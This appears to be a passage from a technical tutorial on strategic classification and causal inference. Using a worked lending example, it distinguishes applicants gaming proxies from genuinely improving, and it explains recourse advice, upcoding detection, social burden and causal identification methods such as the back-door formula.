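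A weaker kind of invariance does hold. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) proposes looking for weights such that, for each feature, the average product of the feature and the prediction error is the same in all environments. Suppose the environments in the example differ only in how much independent variance, v, they add to income. The covariance between income and the error of a predictor bx is then (1 − b)(2 + v) + 1. This is the same for every v only if b = 1, which is the causal weight.

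Missing causes can also be a reason to keep a proxy. In the basic lending model, suppose a recession lowers everyone's repayment by m at every income. The error of the predictor that uses income alone rises to 1 + m². The error of the predictor that uses both income and record rises only to 0.5 + m²/4, because the recession also worsens the record, so the prediction falls along with repayment. When m is 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5.

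Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, found the same pattern in simulations of an outcome with one recorded cause, one unrecorded cause and a proxy for the unrecorded one. Shifting the average of the unrecorded cause made the proxy more valuable, while adding enough noise to the proxy made it harmful. They also point out that when the unrecorded cause shifts, no set of features keeps an invariant relation to the outcome, so a method that requires one can't select any. If the method falls back on the overall average, it predicts worse than the recorded cause alone.

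### Responses that depend on hidden traits

So far everyone's income has risen by the same amount. Real responses may depend on traits that the lender cannot see. Take the basic model again, in which income and the noise in repayment are independent, and suppose that careless people, who have a low U_Y, make the greatest effort to raise their incomes because they most need the loan. To keep the sums simple, let each person's income change by −U_Y, so that the most careful people let theirs slip:

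X = U_X − U_Y
Y = X + U_Y = U_X

People with income x now repay x/2 on average. The causal effect of income on repayment and the overall error of the predictor x are both still 1. But the errors now depend on income in a way that hurts the lender. It expects people with an income of 2 to repay 2, and they repay only 1 on average. It underestimates how much people with low incomes will repay, and rejects them. The applicants' response to the rule created a hidden common cause that did not exist in the old data.

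Christiansen and colleagues prove that past data are not always enough to identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case error under intervention. In their linear example, an intervention sets the feature to a multiple of the hidden variable. Many models fit the past data equally well but imply different scales for that variable, and so different outcomes after the intervention. For any weight on the feature other than the causal one, the gap between its worst-case error and the lowest achievable one can be arbitrarily large under models that fit the data.

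### Reported causes

Lenders rarely observe income itself. They see a figure on a form, and that figure is an effect of true income plus errors and exaggeration. If T is true income and R is reported income, then

Y = T + U_Y
R = T + U_R

In the graph, true income (T) has arrows to repayment (Y) and reported income (R). R has no arrow to Y because writing a higher number on the form doesn't help anyone repay. Reported income is therefore a proxy feature by the definition used here, even though most people would list income as a cause of repayment.

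With all variances equal to 1, the best predictor from reported income is r/2, with an error of 1.5. If everyone exaggerates by m, the error becomes 1.5 + m²/4. The only predictor based on r that is safe from unlimited exaggeration ignores r and predicts 0 for everyone, with an error of 2. The figures match those in the wealth example because here too a hidden common cause, true income, affects both the report and the outcome. But unlike a rise in income in that example, exaggeration brings no extra repayment.

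If the lender gets an accurate figure from an employer or a tax office, then R equals T and the feature is a cause. Whether a feature is causal therefore depends partly on how the institution collects it. The relation can also change without applicants lying. Zuo and Wang note that new measurement or reporting practices can weaken a proxy, and a redesigned form could make reported income a weaker proxy in this way.

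### Causal, cheap to change and stable are different properties

Three properties of a feature are often conflated in discussions of strategic prediction: whether it causes the outcome, whether it is easy, hard or impossible to change, and whether its relation to the outcome stays the same after people respond or circumstances change. The table gives a lending example of each combination.

| | Relation stays the same | Relation changes |
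|---|---|---|
| Cause, cheap to change | Automatic payments, if the lender used to assign them at random | Automatic payments, if careful people used to choose them |
| Cause, expensive to change | Verified income, if nothing unrecorded affects both income and repayment | Verified income, if family wealth affects both and incomes shift |
| Proxy, cheap to change | The time of day at which people apply, while nobody knows that it counts | A payment record that a firm can clean up |
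| Proxy, impossible to change | Age, while it goes with the same unrecorded traits, such as work experience | Place of birth, after the main employer there closes |

The gameable features are the cheap proxies, and a secret is the only thing that keeps the time of day useful. Age is the opposite case. Nobody can become older to get a loan, so a lender that drops age because it isn't a cause loses information and gains no protection against applicants' responses. (Researchers disagree about whether traits that nobody can change count as causes at all. Nastl and Hardt mention the debate and treat sex as a cause of diabetes. For the accuracy of a predictor, the answer matters less than whether the relation will last.)

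Automatic payments appear in both columns because their link to fewer missed instalments can have two sources. They prevent missed instalments whoever uses them. But if mainly careful people chose them in the past, part of the link in the old data comes from carefulness, and that part disappears once careless people sign up to improve their scores.

### Two kinds of shift

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) work out how the distribution changes when people respond to a classifier as in Hardt and colleagues' model. They divide the features into causes of the outcome and proxies, which correlate with unrecorded causes. People can change their features but not the unrecorded causes.

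If the classifier uses only proxies, people's responses to it change both the distribution of the features and P(Y | features). People who change their features keep their original outcomes, so the new P(Y | features) at any point is an average of the old values at the points where the people now there started, weighted by how many started at each.

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a record of at least 1, and applicants can buy up to four units of record. Everyone with a record between −3 and 1 then moves to exactly 1. People with a record of 1 used to repay 0.67 on average. The newcomers repay −0.42 on average, which is below the average for all applicants.

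If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, people's responses change only the distribution of the features, as when applicants took better-paid jobs. P(Y | features) stays the same in that example because each applicant's response depends only on their income, which is independent of the unrecorded causes. If the classifier also uses non-causal features, or if the causal features are correlated with the unrecorded causes, P(Y | features) generally changes too.

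Horowitz and Rosenfeld see a trade-off between causal features and proxies, in which causal features are not always the better choice. For a classifier based on proxies, old data and a model of how hard it is for people to change their features are enough to calculate the best rule, because changing a proxy doesn't change the outcome. A classifier based on causal features can lead people to change those features to values the lender has never observed. In one synthetic test, people with good outcomes who changed their causal feature moved into a range where outcomes were bad, and the best classifier used only the proxy.

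The researchers tested a related case on a public spam dataset, using simulated responses and labels from a function they had built. Raising one causal feature improved the outcome within the range of the old data and worsened it beyond that range. A method that accounted for responses but treated outcomes as fixed led 7.2% of users to change from positive to negative. Its predicted accuracy was about 91%, but its actual accuracy was 84%. The researchers' own method, which also estimated how outcomes would change, reached 92%. The test shows how such a failure could happen, but it isn't evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers built the reversal into the labels.

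### When a causal rule makes no errors

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after people respond to it, even though it never observes the hidden cause.

Suppose, for example, that someone repays if x + u is at least 1, where x is income and u is an unrecorded trait that is either 0 or 1. People with an income below 0 never repay, and people with an income of 1 or more always do. Between 0 and 1, repayment depends on the trait. The lender approves incomes of at least 1. If a loan is valuable enough that people will raise their income by one unit to get it, everyone between 0 and 1 moves up to 1, gets the loan and repays it. Those who start below 0 either reach 1 and repay, or stay below 1 and are rightly rejected.

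The lender makes no mistakes because it has moved everyone out of the range where it would have to guess. If people could raise their income by only half a unit, the lender would still wrongly reject those with an income between 0 and 0.5 and a trait of 1. If the rule also rewarded a proxy, some people would reach the threshold without raising their income, and some of them would default.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

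- The causal features and the hidden cause together determine the outcome, with no further chance involved.
- Moving the causal features in the favourable direction never makes the outcome worse, and that direction is the same for everyone.
- From any uncertain point, a limited change in the causal features makes a good outcome certain, and people value approval enough to pay for that change.

The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable classifier exists. To find it, the lender has to know at what income repayment becomes certain. The basic lending model does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because with normally distributed noise no income guarantees repayment. Many real outcomes probably don't meet them either, since even a well-paid borrower can fall ill and default.

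For outcomes that involve chance, Góis and colleagues divide the loss measured after people respond into three parts. They use the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the predicted probability of the actual outcome falls.

1. Entropy is the randomness that would remain even if the lender knew the hidden cause.
2. Incomplete information error is the loss from not knowing the hidden cause, for the best predictor that the chosen features allow.
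3. Transfer error is the extra loss from having fitted the predictor to data from before the response.

A predictor based on causal features has no transfer error, and its total loss has an upper bound. A predictor that uses all features may lose less from incomplete information, but its transfer error has no general upper bound. The lending model has the same tradeoff: ignoring the record adds 0.5 to the squared error whatever applicants do, while using it adds m²/4 once they pad it by m.

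The zero transfer error depends on the paper's assumption that the hidden cause affects the outcome and the proxies but not the causal features. In the paper's loan example, the causal feature is income, the proxy is education and the hidden cause is socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic status probably affects income. If it does, the wealth example applies, and a predictor that uses only income and was fitted to old data has a transfer error of m²/4 after incomes rise by m.

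The main experiments use simulated data from a model with one causal feature, one proxy and a binary hidden cause. As people's budgets grew, the best linear classifier put less and less weight on the proxy, and eventually none. When budgets were larger than the lender had planned for, classifiers that used the proxy made more errors, while those that used only the causal feature did not. Another experiment takes the observed feature from real data but is otherwise synthetic. These results confirm that the theorems describe the model correctly, but they cannot show whether real applicants or real hidden causes behave like the simulated ones.

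### Effects on applicants

Góis and colleagues also find that, under the paper's assumptions, applicants' average benefit after costs falls in the short term when a lender that cares only about accuracy anticipates their responses. The lender raises its standards, so fewer combinations of features lead to approval.

The answer can change if a loan that someone fails to repay also harms the borrower, for instance because they lose their home. Let δ be the value of approval and δ₂ the harm from being approved and then defaulting. Applicants gain on average from the stricter rule if

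δ₂ > (extra cost of responding + δ × share who lose approval) / (share who no longer default on a loan)

The last group includes people who now raise their income instead of padding a proxy, as well as people the lender no longer approves.

Suppose approval is worth 1 to an applicant and the stricter rule makes applicants spend 0.05 more on average. Under that rule, 5% of applicants lose loans they would have repaid, 5% lose loans they would have defaulted on, and 20% switch from padding to a real improvement and now repay. Applicants then gain on average if the harm a default does them is above a threshold of (0.05 + 0.10)/0.25 = 0.6. If nobody switched to a real improvement and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would be 3.

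## Telling gaming from improvement

Applicants fare better under a strict rule if it leads them to raise their incomes instead of padding their records. Miller and colleagues define this difference with the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its classifier counts contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this contribute more. The extra work makes them better engineers if people learn by contributing (contributions → skill), but it leaves their skill unchanged if skill leads people to contribute (skill → contributions).

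### Measuring improvement

Miller and colleagues treat a response as an intervention that depends on the person's original features x. With Δ(x, f) for the features the person ends up with under the rule f, improvement is the average outcome after the response minus the average outcome before it:

I(f) = E_x[ E[Y_{X := Δ(x, f)} | X = x] ] − E[Y]

The rule is like a medical treatment given to everyone, and I(f) is the rule's average effect on the outcome. If applicants respond to a lender's rule only by padding their records, I(f) is 0. If they all raise their incomes by 0.5, I(f) is 0.5 in the basic lending model.

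Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Even a rule that nobody responds to therefore counts as encouraging gaming. Because I(f) is an average, it can hide differences between people, so they also define I(f; x) for people who start with features x.

### The same graph with different costs

It would be convenient if scoring causes always encouraged improvement and scoring proxies always encouraged gaming. Miller and colleagues disprove the second half with the equations of the basic lending model. Suppose the score is simply the record, z, and an applicant's benefit equals the score. Changing income by a and the record by b costs

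½(C11·a² + 2·C12·ab + C22·b²)

C11 and C22 determine how much effort each change takes, and C12 determines how making one change affects the effort needed for the other. If C12 is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising each separately. In this example, we assume that C11·C22 − C12² = 1 to simplify the algebra.

The applicant maximises b minus the cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

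C11·a + C12·b = 0
C12·a + C22·b = 1

with the solution a = −C12 and b = C11. Repayment rises one for one with income, so I(f) = −C12.

| C11 | C12 | C22 | Change in income | Change in record | I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In the first row, applicants only pad their records. The second row might describe a credit counsellor who, for a single fee, tidies the client's record and helps them find better-paid work. In that row, padding alone would bring a net benefit of at most 0.25, while doing both brings 0.5. In the third row, padding gets easier for people who earn less, perhaps because disputing entries takes up working hours, and the rule makes repayment worse.

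All three rows have the same causal graph and the same rule, so you can't tell from the graph alone what a rule encourages. Scoring the cause is safer in this example, because if the lender scored income instead, repayment would rise by C22, which is positive in every row.

In the lending model, an extra unit of income raises repayment, which raises the record without any padding. The calculation assumes that applicants ignore this effect and treat padding as the only way to change the record. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes such knock-on effects in people's responses. With the costs in the first row, an applicant who foresaw this effect would earn one unit more and also pad by one unit, so I(f) would be 1 instead of 0.

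### Rewarding the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start from how people spend their time. In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework from the web, and the teacher sees only the two marks.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Studying then raises the test mark less than cheating does, and the homework mark less than copying does. But if the test counts for a share w of the grade and homework for the rest, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3w, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying raises the grade most if w is between one third and two thirds.

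If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, no weighting would work, because cheating or copying would always add at least 1.5. The general condition for this example is

(studying's effect on the test / cheating's effect on the test) + (studying's effect on homework / copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

The two ratios are the hours of cheating and the hours of copying that together would replace one hour of studying. If they add up to less than 1, the student can get the same marks in less time and use the time left over to raise them further.

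Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. If some rule that rewards higher feature values can bring about a given pattern of effort, then a weighted sum of the features can too, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to classification, more general cost functions, and people who don't fully understand the rule or the causal graph.

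*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a similar condition from earlier work, under which a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving raises the score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming does. The classroom example shows that this comparison has to use the whole score, since studying is less efficient than gaming on each mark taken separately.

The teacher in this model already knows how much each activity adds to each mark and which activity counts as learning. Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge.

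### What a reliable procedure would have to know

Suppose a program could take any data distribution and any cost function and return a rule that encourages improvement, or report failure if no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that this program could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. It would only need to be told which variables have a direct link. For the link between record and repayment, the proof works as follows:

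1. Treat repayment as the outcome.
2. Choose a cost function that makes changing the record free and makes any other change cost more than a decision could be worth.
3. Run the program. If the record causes repayment, some change to the record raises average repayment, so the program must return a rule. If repayment causes the record, no change to the record can affect repayment, so the program must report failure.

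One run per link gives the direction of every arrow. The right change may depend on the record's original value, which disappears once the applicant changes the record. The proof therefore gives the rule a second copy of the record that is too hard for applicants to alter.

Past data are not enough, because the original lending model and the one with reversed arrows generate the same data. If only the record can change, the program should report failure for the original model and return a rule for the reversed one. It receives the same data and costs for each model, so it can't do both.

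The theorem requires bounded variables and an assumption about every arrow V → W: some change to V, chosen in light of the other recorded variables, must raise the average of W. This holds in models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, provided that the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails for

Y = εX

where ε is independent of X and has an average of 0. For instance, X could be the stake on a fair coin toss and Y the winnings. The stake affects how much a gambler wins or loses, but average winnings are 0 at every stake. The program would report failure although X causes Y.

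The theorem shows only that a method that finds improving rules in every case must also solve a causal problem, which people can often do with experiments or background knowledge. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se", meaning that they don't show that finding improving rules takes an infeasible amount of computation or data. A lender without a fully reliable method may also find an improving rule by luck. For example, a rule that scores only the record is an improving one if the costs happen to be those in the second row of the table.

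*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that causal graphs require domain knowledge that is often unavailable. Its model allows for both manipulation and improvement without first sorting the features into causes and proxies. But any such model still needs a causal assumption about how responses change the outcome.

The causal knowledge can also be implicit in the cost function. Several papers assume an outcome-monotonic cost, meaning that changes that do not improve the expected outcome are free and larger improvements cost more than smaller ones. Anyone who can write down such a function can read the causes from it, because raising or lowering a feature costs something only if that change improves the expected outcome. In a linear example in the paper, a feature that can be raised or lowered for free is not a cause. An outcome-monotonic cost function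 for the lending model would therefore make padding free, although credit-repair firms charge for it.

### Advice to rejected applicants

Lenders in the United States must give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues note in *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019) that one purpose of this requirement is to teach people how they could get a different result. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask whether the advice stays valid once many people follow it and the institution refits its predictor.

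In their example, a company's predictor has learned that suitable software engineers tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to pursue either. A degree teaches them engineering, but free tools can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use these tools, the refitted predictor may ignore GitHub and reject the people who followed the advice.

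The paper compares three ways of choosing what to recommend:

- Counterfactual explanations recommend the cheapest change in features that the current predictor would accept.
- Causal recourse recommends the cheapest intervention that is likely to lead to acceptance, taking knock-on effects into account.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse recommends the cheapest intervention that is likely to make the applicant qualified.

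König and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden common causes, refitting can invalidate advice for only two reasons. Either people have changed an effect of the outcome, as with GitHub, or the institution used such an effect to decide who should get which advice. The second reason can invalidate even advice to change a cause.

Suppose half the applicants have a degree, and a hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, of whom 55% are qualified, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

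The company advises the people it rejects to get a degree. Once they have one, they look the same as other graduates, but only 18% of these new graduates are qualified, because they all started with an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they make up a fifth of the data, the share of all graduates who are qualified falls to 43%, and the company begins to reject everyone with a degree.

The degree produced improvement, since it made some people qualified. But a method that recommended a degree only to people with at least an even chance of becoming qualified would not have recommended it to anyone here.

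This problem does not arise in the basic lending model. The gap between an applicant's record and income equals U_Y + U_Z. If the applicant earns more and the record updates accordingly, the gap stays the same, and the lender can infer as much about the noise from it as before. The formula (x + z)/2 is still correct, so advice to raise income remains valid. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes also stays valid if chance factors are redrawn for each application.

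The researchers tested the methods on five sets of artificial equations and on a model of college grades, fitted to real data using an assumed causal graph. A third of the data for refitting came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, refitting lowered these people's acceptance rate by nearly 80% under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. Under the improvement-focused method, their acceptance rate didn't change in any setting. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes to bring out the contrast, so the drop is not an estimate of what would happen to real applicants.

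Avasarala and colleagues design the rule and the advice together. The lender retrains repeatedly on predicted responses to its advice, and the weights converge under a condition like the one for performative prediction. In tests on real and partly synthetic credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less reason to game them. To use the method, the lender must know how strongly each feature affects the others and the outcome.

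Good causal advice can still fail if places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes rejected candidates who reach the old threshold of 0.51 but find that competition among them has raised it. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that developers should share responsibility for keeping advice valid when they choose an updated model.

### Detecting gaming in data

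An institution may also want to know who is already gaming its rule. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays contracted insurers according to the diagnoses they report, so an insurer can earn more by reporting extra ones. This illegal practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year, according to a figure the paper cites.

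Suppose an insurer's patients have a true diagnosis rate of d*. In the paper's model, the insurer reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λc(d − d*)

Here R is the payment, c is the cost of misreporting, and λ measures how strongly that cost deters the insurer. The insurers that misreport most have the lowest λ.

Reported rates alone can be misleading. If R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, each insurer exaggerates by 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5%, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12%, so it reports about 13.7%. B looks worse because its reported rate is higher, although A exaggerates three times as much. Nobody can calculate λ from the reports without knowing the true rates.

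Chang and colleagues instead ask what each insurer would have reported for the other's patients. This makes the insurer a "treatment" and the reported diagnosis its outcome. The answers are enough to rank insurers by λ under several assumptions:

- The data include every patient characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis.
- Every insurer could have patients of every kind.
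- All insurers face the same payment and cost functions.
- Any remaining difference between insurers comes from gaming.

In artificial data with 20 agents whose populations differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best causal method caught, on average, 86% of the five agents that gamed the most. An anomaly detector caught 52%. When the populations didn't differ, the causal method had no advantage.

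The evidence from real data is much weaker. The researchers used records of 37,893 Medicare enrollees, treated each US state as one agent and ranked the states by how readily they diagnosed diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 state statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved the prevalence of for-profit providers, a suspected cause of upcoding. But only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05, and its correlation was 0.29. With 104 comparisons, about five p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance.

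Chang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the quality of care could also explain the ranking. If doctors in one state look harder for diabetes, the method counts the extra diagnoses as gaming. The researchers warn that people could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, and suggest first running the method for a while without acting on its results.

### The social cost of strict rules

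Instead of looking for individual offenders, an institution can raise its threshold for everyone. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, study what this costs people who deserved acceptance anyway. They define the social burden of a rule f as the average minimum cost of getting accepted for people with a good outcome, whether or not they choose to pay it:

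B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | Y = 1 ]

Suppose applicants' probabilities of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Approval is worth 1 to each of them, and raising their apparent probability by 0.1 costs 0.4 without changing whether they repay. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above gets a loan, and 69% of the lender's decisions are correct. With a threshold of 0.75, only those who start at 0.5 or above get one. Accuracy reaches its maximum of 75%, but the social burden rises from 0.17 to 0.56.

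Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off always holds when costs are outcome-monotonic. They define these costs by the predicted probability of a good outcome, whereas Miller and colleagues use the causal effect. Once people respond, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary threshold of 0.5 also has a higher social burden. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against social burden, which will often mean a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

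The burden can also fall unequally. If every change costs one group 1.5 times as much as another, but the groups are otherwise identical, the gap between their burdens in the example grows from 0.08 to 0.28. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the threshold therefore widened the gap in burden at every level they assumed for the cost of changing a score.

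These results also assume that people's responses never change their outcomes. Góis and colleagues show that applicants can gain from a stricter rule when features do cause the outcome.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

I(f) measures changes in an outcome the institution has chosen. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response "gaming" often implies a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Burrell and colleagues make a similar criticism of Hardt and colleagues' original paper, whose definition of gaming focuses on harm to the classifier.

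Burrell and colleagues collected 8,875 tweets about Twitter's algorithm and closely examined a sample. Many users tried to control what the algorithm did, for example to reach a wider audience or manage their own communities. Some of these efforts harmed other users, and some had social value. The researchers cite the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, who describe the motives for gaming as ranging "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble".

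Operators have a stake in what they count as gaming. Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* summarises research finding that social media companies' rules on manipulation seem to reflect their commercial interests more than any coherent idea of authenticity. *From threat to opportunity* (2025) adds that technology companies often cite the risk of gaming to justify keeping their algorithms secret.

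Sometimes the problem is the rule itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about tools that predict risk in child welfare cases. If using food stamps or public housing raises a family's risk score, parents may avoid help they need, which would lower their score but could leave their children worse off.

Suppose, in the lending model, that a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment and the applicant gets the entry corrected. The record improves but repayment doesn't, so I(f) is 0, just as it is for padding. But the correction makes the lender's data more accurate. If applicants corrected every error, including those in their favour, the record would equal repayment, and a lender that refitted its predictor could predict repayment perfectly.

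## Estimating causal effects from past data

To tell gaming from improvement, a lender has to know how much repayment would change if applicants changed a given feature. Suppose it knows the causal graph and has years of records, but has never run an experiment. Whether it can estimate this effect from the records depends on the graph and on assumptions it cannot confirm from the records.

### Identification

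Data identify a causal quantity if, together with stated assumptions, they leave only one possible value for it. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) require that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data give the same value for the quantity. The basic lending model and its reversed version don't meet this requirement, because they give different values for the effect of the record on repayment. Once the lender knows that repayment causes the record, that effect must be 0.

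Identification concerns what unlimited data would reveal. Where it fails, a larger sample doesn't help.

### The back-door condition

Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, and some applicants have taken a course in household budgeting.

| | Took the course | Repaid, with course | Repaid, without course |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Low income | 20% | 70% | 65% |
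| All applicants | 50% | 90% | 70% |

The raw gap between people who took the course and people who did not is 20 points. Income accounts for most of this gap, because 80% of the people who took the course have a high income, compared with 20% of those who did not. Within each income group, the gap is 5 points.

To estimate repayment if everyone took the course, the lender weights each income group's repayment rate by the group's share of all applicants. The result is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, not 90%. If nobody took the course, 77.5% would repay, so its effect is 5 points. Since 80% repay now, making the course compulsory would add 2.5 points.

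With c for the course, h for income and y for repayment, the two calculations are

P(y | c) = Σ_h P(y | c, h) P(h | c)
P(y | do(c)) = Σ_h P(y | c, h) P(h)

They differ only in the weights. The first uses the incomes of people who chose the course, and the second uses everyone's.

This adjustment gives the causal effect if it satisfies Pearl's back-door condition. A back-door path connects the course to repayment and starts with an arrow into the course. The only one here is course ← income → repayment. To satisfy the condition, the lender must adjust for a set of recorded variables that blocks every back-door path and includes no effect of the course. Adjusting for a common cause or a middle link in a chain blocks a path through it. A variable at which two arrows meet blocks the path without adjustment, and adjusting for it can open the path.

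Adding variables can therefore bias the estimate of an effect. In the basic lending model, income has an effect of 1 on repayment, and a regression on income alone gives that value. If the lender adds the payment record, the predictions improve but the weight on income drops to 0.5, as in the formula (x + z)/2. The record is an effect of repayment, so comparing people with the same record hides part of income's effect.

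### The front-door formula and the do-calculus

Sometimes nobody has recorded the common cause, but the lender can observe the step through which the course works. Suppose careful people are more likely to take the course and more likely to repay, and carefulness is not in the data. Suppose also that the course helps only by getting people to write a budget, and that carefulness affects who writes one only through the course. With b for having a budget or not, the front-door formula is

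P(y | do(c)) = Σ_b P(b | c) Σ_c′ P(y | b, c′) P(c′)

The inner sum gives the repayment rate for each value of b, adjusted for course attendance to block the path through carefulness. The outer sum weights those rates by how often the course leads to a budget.

Suppose half of applicants take the course, and 80% of them write a budget, compared with 20% of the rest. Among people who took the course, 95% repay with a budget and 85% without. Among the others, the rates are 75% and 65%. A budget adds 10 points to the repayment rate in both groups, and the course raises the share of people with a budget by 60 points, so the course's effect on repayment is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, while the raw gap in repayment between the two groups is 26 points.

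The formula fails if the course also works in another way, such as by frightening people about debt. Stith and colleagues note that practitioners use the front-door setting much less than the back-door one.

Pearl's do-calculus covers graphs that fit neither pattern. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do( ), and each applies if the graph, with certain arrows removed, shows a particular independence. One rule adds or drops an observation, another exchanges do(c) for an observed c, and the third adds or drops a do( ) altogether. The back-door formula for the course takes three steps:

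1. Split repayment by income: P(y | do(c)) = Σ_h P(y | do(c), h) P(h | do(c)).
2. The course does not affect income, so P(h | do(c)) becomes P(h).
3. Among people with the same income, nothing but the course's own effect links it to repayment, so P(y | do(c), h) becomes P(y | c, h).

The rules are complete, meaning that if the graph and the data identify an effect, some sequence of the rules produces a formula for it. Stith and colleagues credit this result to two 2006 papers, one by Shpitser and Pearl and one by Huang and Valtorta. If no sequence produces a formula, finding one requires assumptions beyond the graph. In the lending example with family wealth, no formula for the effect of income on repayment exists when the data contain only those two variables. The lender needs data on wealth, an experiment, or further assumptions, such as linear equations together with an instrumental variable,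 which is a source of variation in income that affects repayment only through income.

### The effect on the people who respond

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) distinguishes the average effect across a population from the average effect on those who received the treatment. A lender that is about to reward people for taking the course needs a third effect, the effect on people who will take it because of the reward.

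This makes no difference with the figures in the table, because the course adds 5 points at both incomes. If it instead added 2 points at high incomes and 8 at low incomes, the average effect would still be 5. But the effect would average 3.2 among past participants, who mostly have high incomes, and 6.8 among everyone else if they now signed up.

The lender can still calculate these numbers because it records income, but it can't when the people who respond differ in ways it doesn't record. Half of the low-income applicants might gain 16 points from the course and the other half nothing. If only those who gain nothing sign up, because they want the certificate, repayment doesn't change, even though 8 points is the correct average gain for their income group.

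This is why Miller and colleagues write the outcome of a response as a counterfactual about the people who respond. Nobody observes what those same people would have done otherwise. Even a perfect experiment on the course would show only that 82.5% repay with it and 77.5% without it. The course might prevent 5% of applicants from defaulting and harm nobody, or it might prevent 22.5% from defaulting and cause another 17.5% to default, say by encouraging them to take on more debt. Both possibilities fit the experiment, but in the second case the effect of a reward depends heavily on who takes it up.

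To estimate the effect of a response from group averages, the lender has to assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those attracted by the reward would benefit as much on average as those who aren't.

### Common causes that nobody recorded

The back-door formula assumes that the lender has recorded enough to block every back-door path. Without that assumption, the data give only a wide range for the course's effect. Half of all applicants took the course, and 90% of them repaid. Had the other half taken it, they might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so if everyone took the course, between 45% and 95% would repay. Of those who didn't take it, 70% repaid, so by the same reasoning, between 35% and 85% would repay if no one took it. The course's effect on the repayment rate is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

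Sensitivity analysis gives narrower answers by asking how strong a missing cause could be. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a formula for the error it introduces. For a model in which the feature has a constant effect, the size of the error is

|ρ| × √R_Y × √(R_D / (1 − R_D)) × S

R_D is the share of the variation in the feature that the missing cause explains after adjusting for recorded causes. R_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome, after also adjusting for the feature. ρ measures how closely the errors the missing cause creates in the feature align with those it creates in the outcome, and S is a scale factor the lender can compute from its data.

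In the wealth example, wealth explains half the variation in income and a third of the variation in repayment that remains once income is known. With ρ = 1 and S = 0.87, the formula gives 0.5, which equals the gap between the regression slope of 1.5 and the true effect of 1. A lender without data on wealth who correctly guessed these two limits would conclude that the effect lies between 1 and 2.

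Researchers often report a single number instead, the robustness value. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as the minimum strength at which a missing cause, equally associated with treatment and outcome, would reduce the estimate to zero. Here it is about 79%. Wealth is far weaker than that, yet it has inflated the estimate by half. A high robustness value makes it likely that an effect exists but gives little information about its size.

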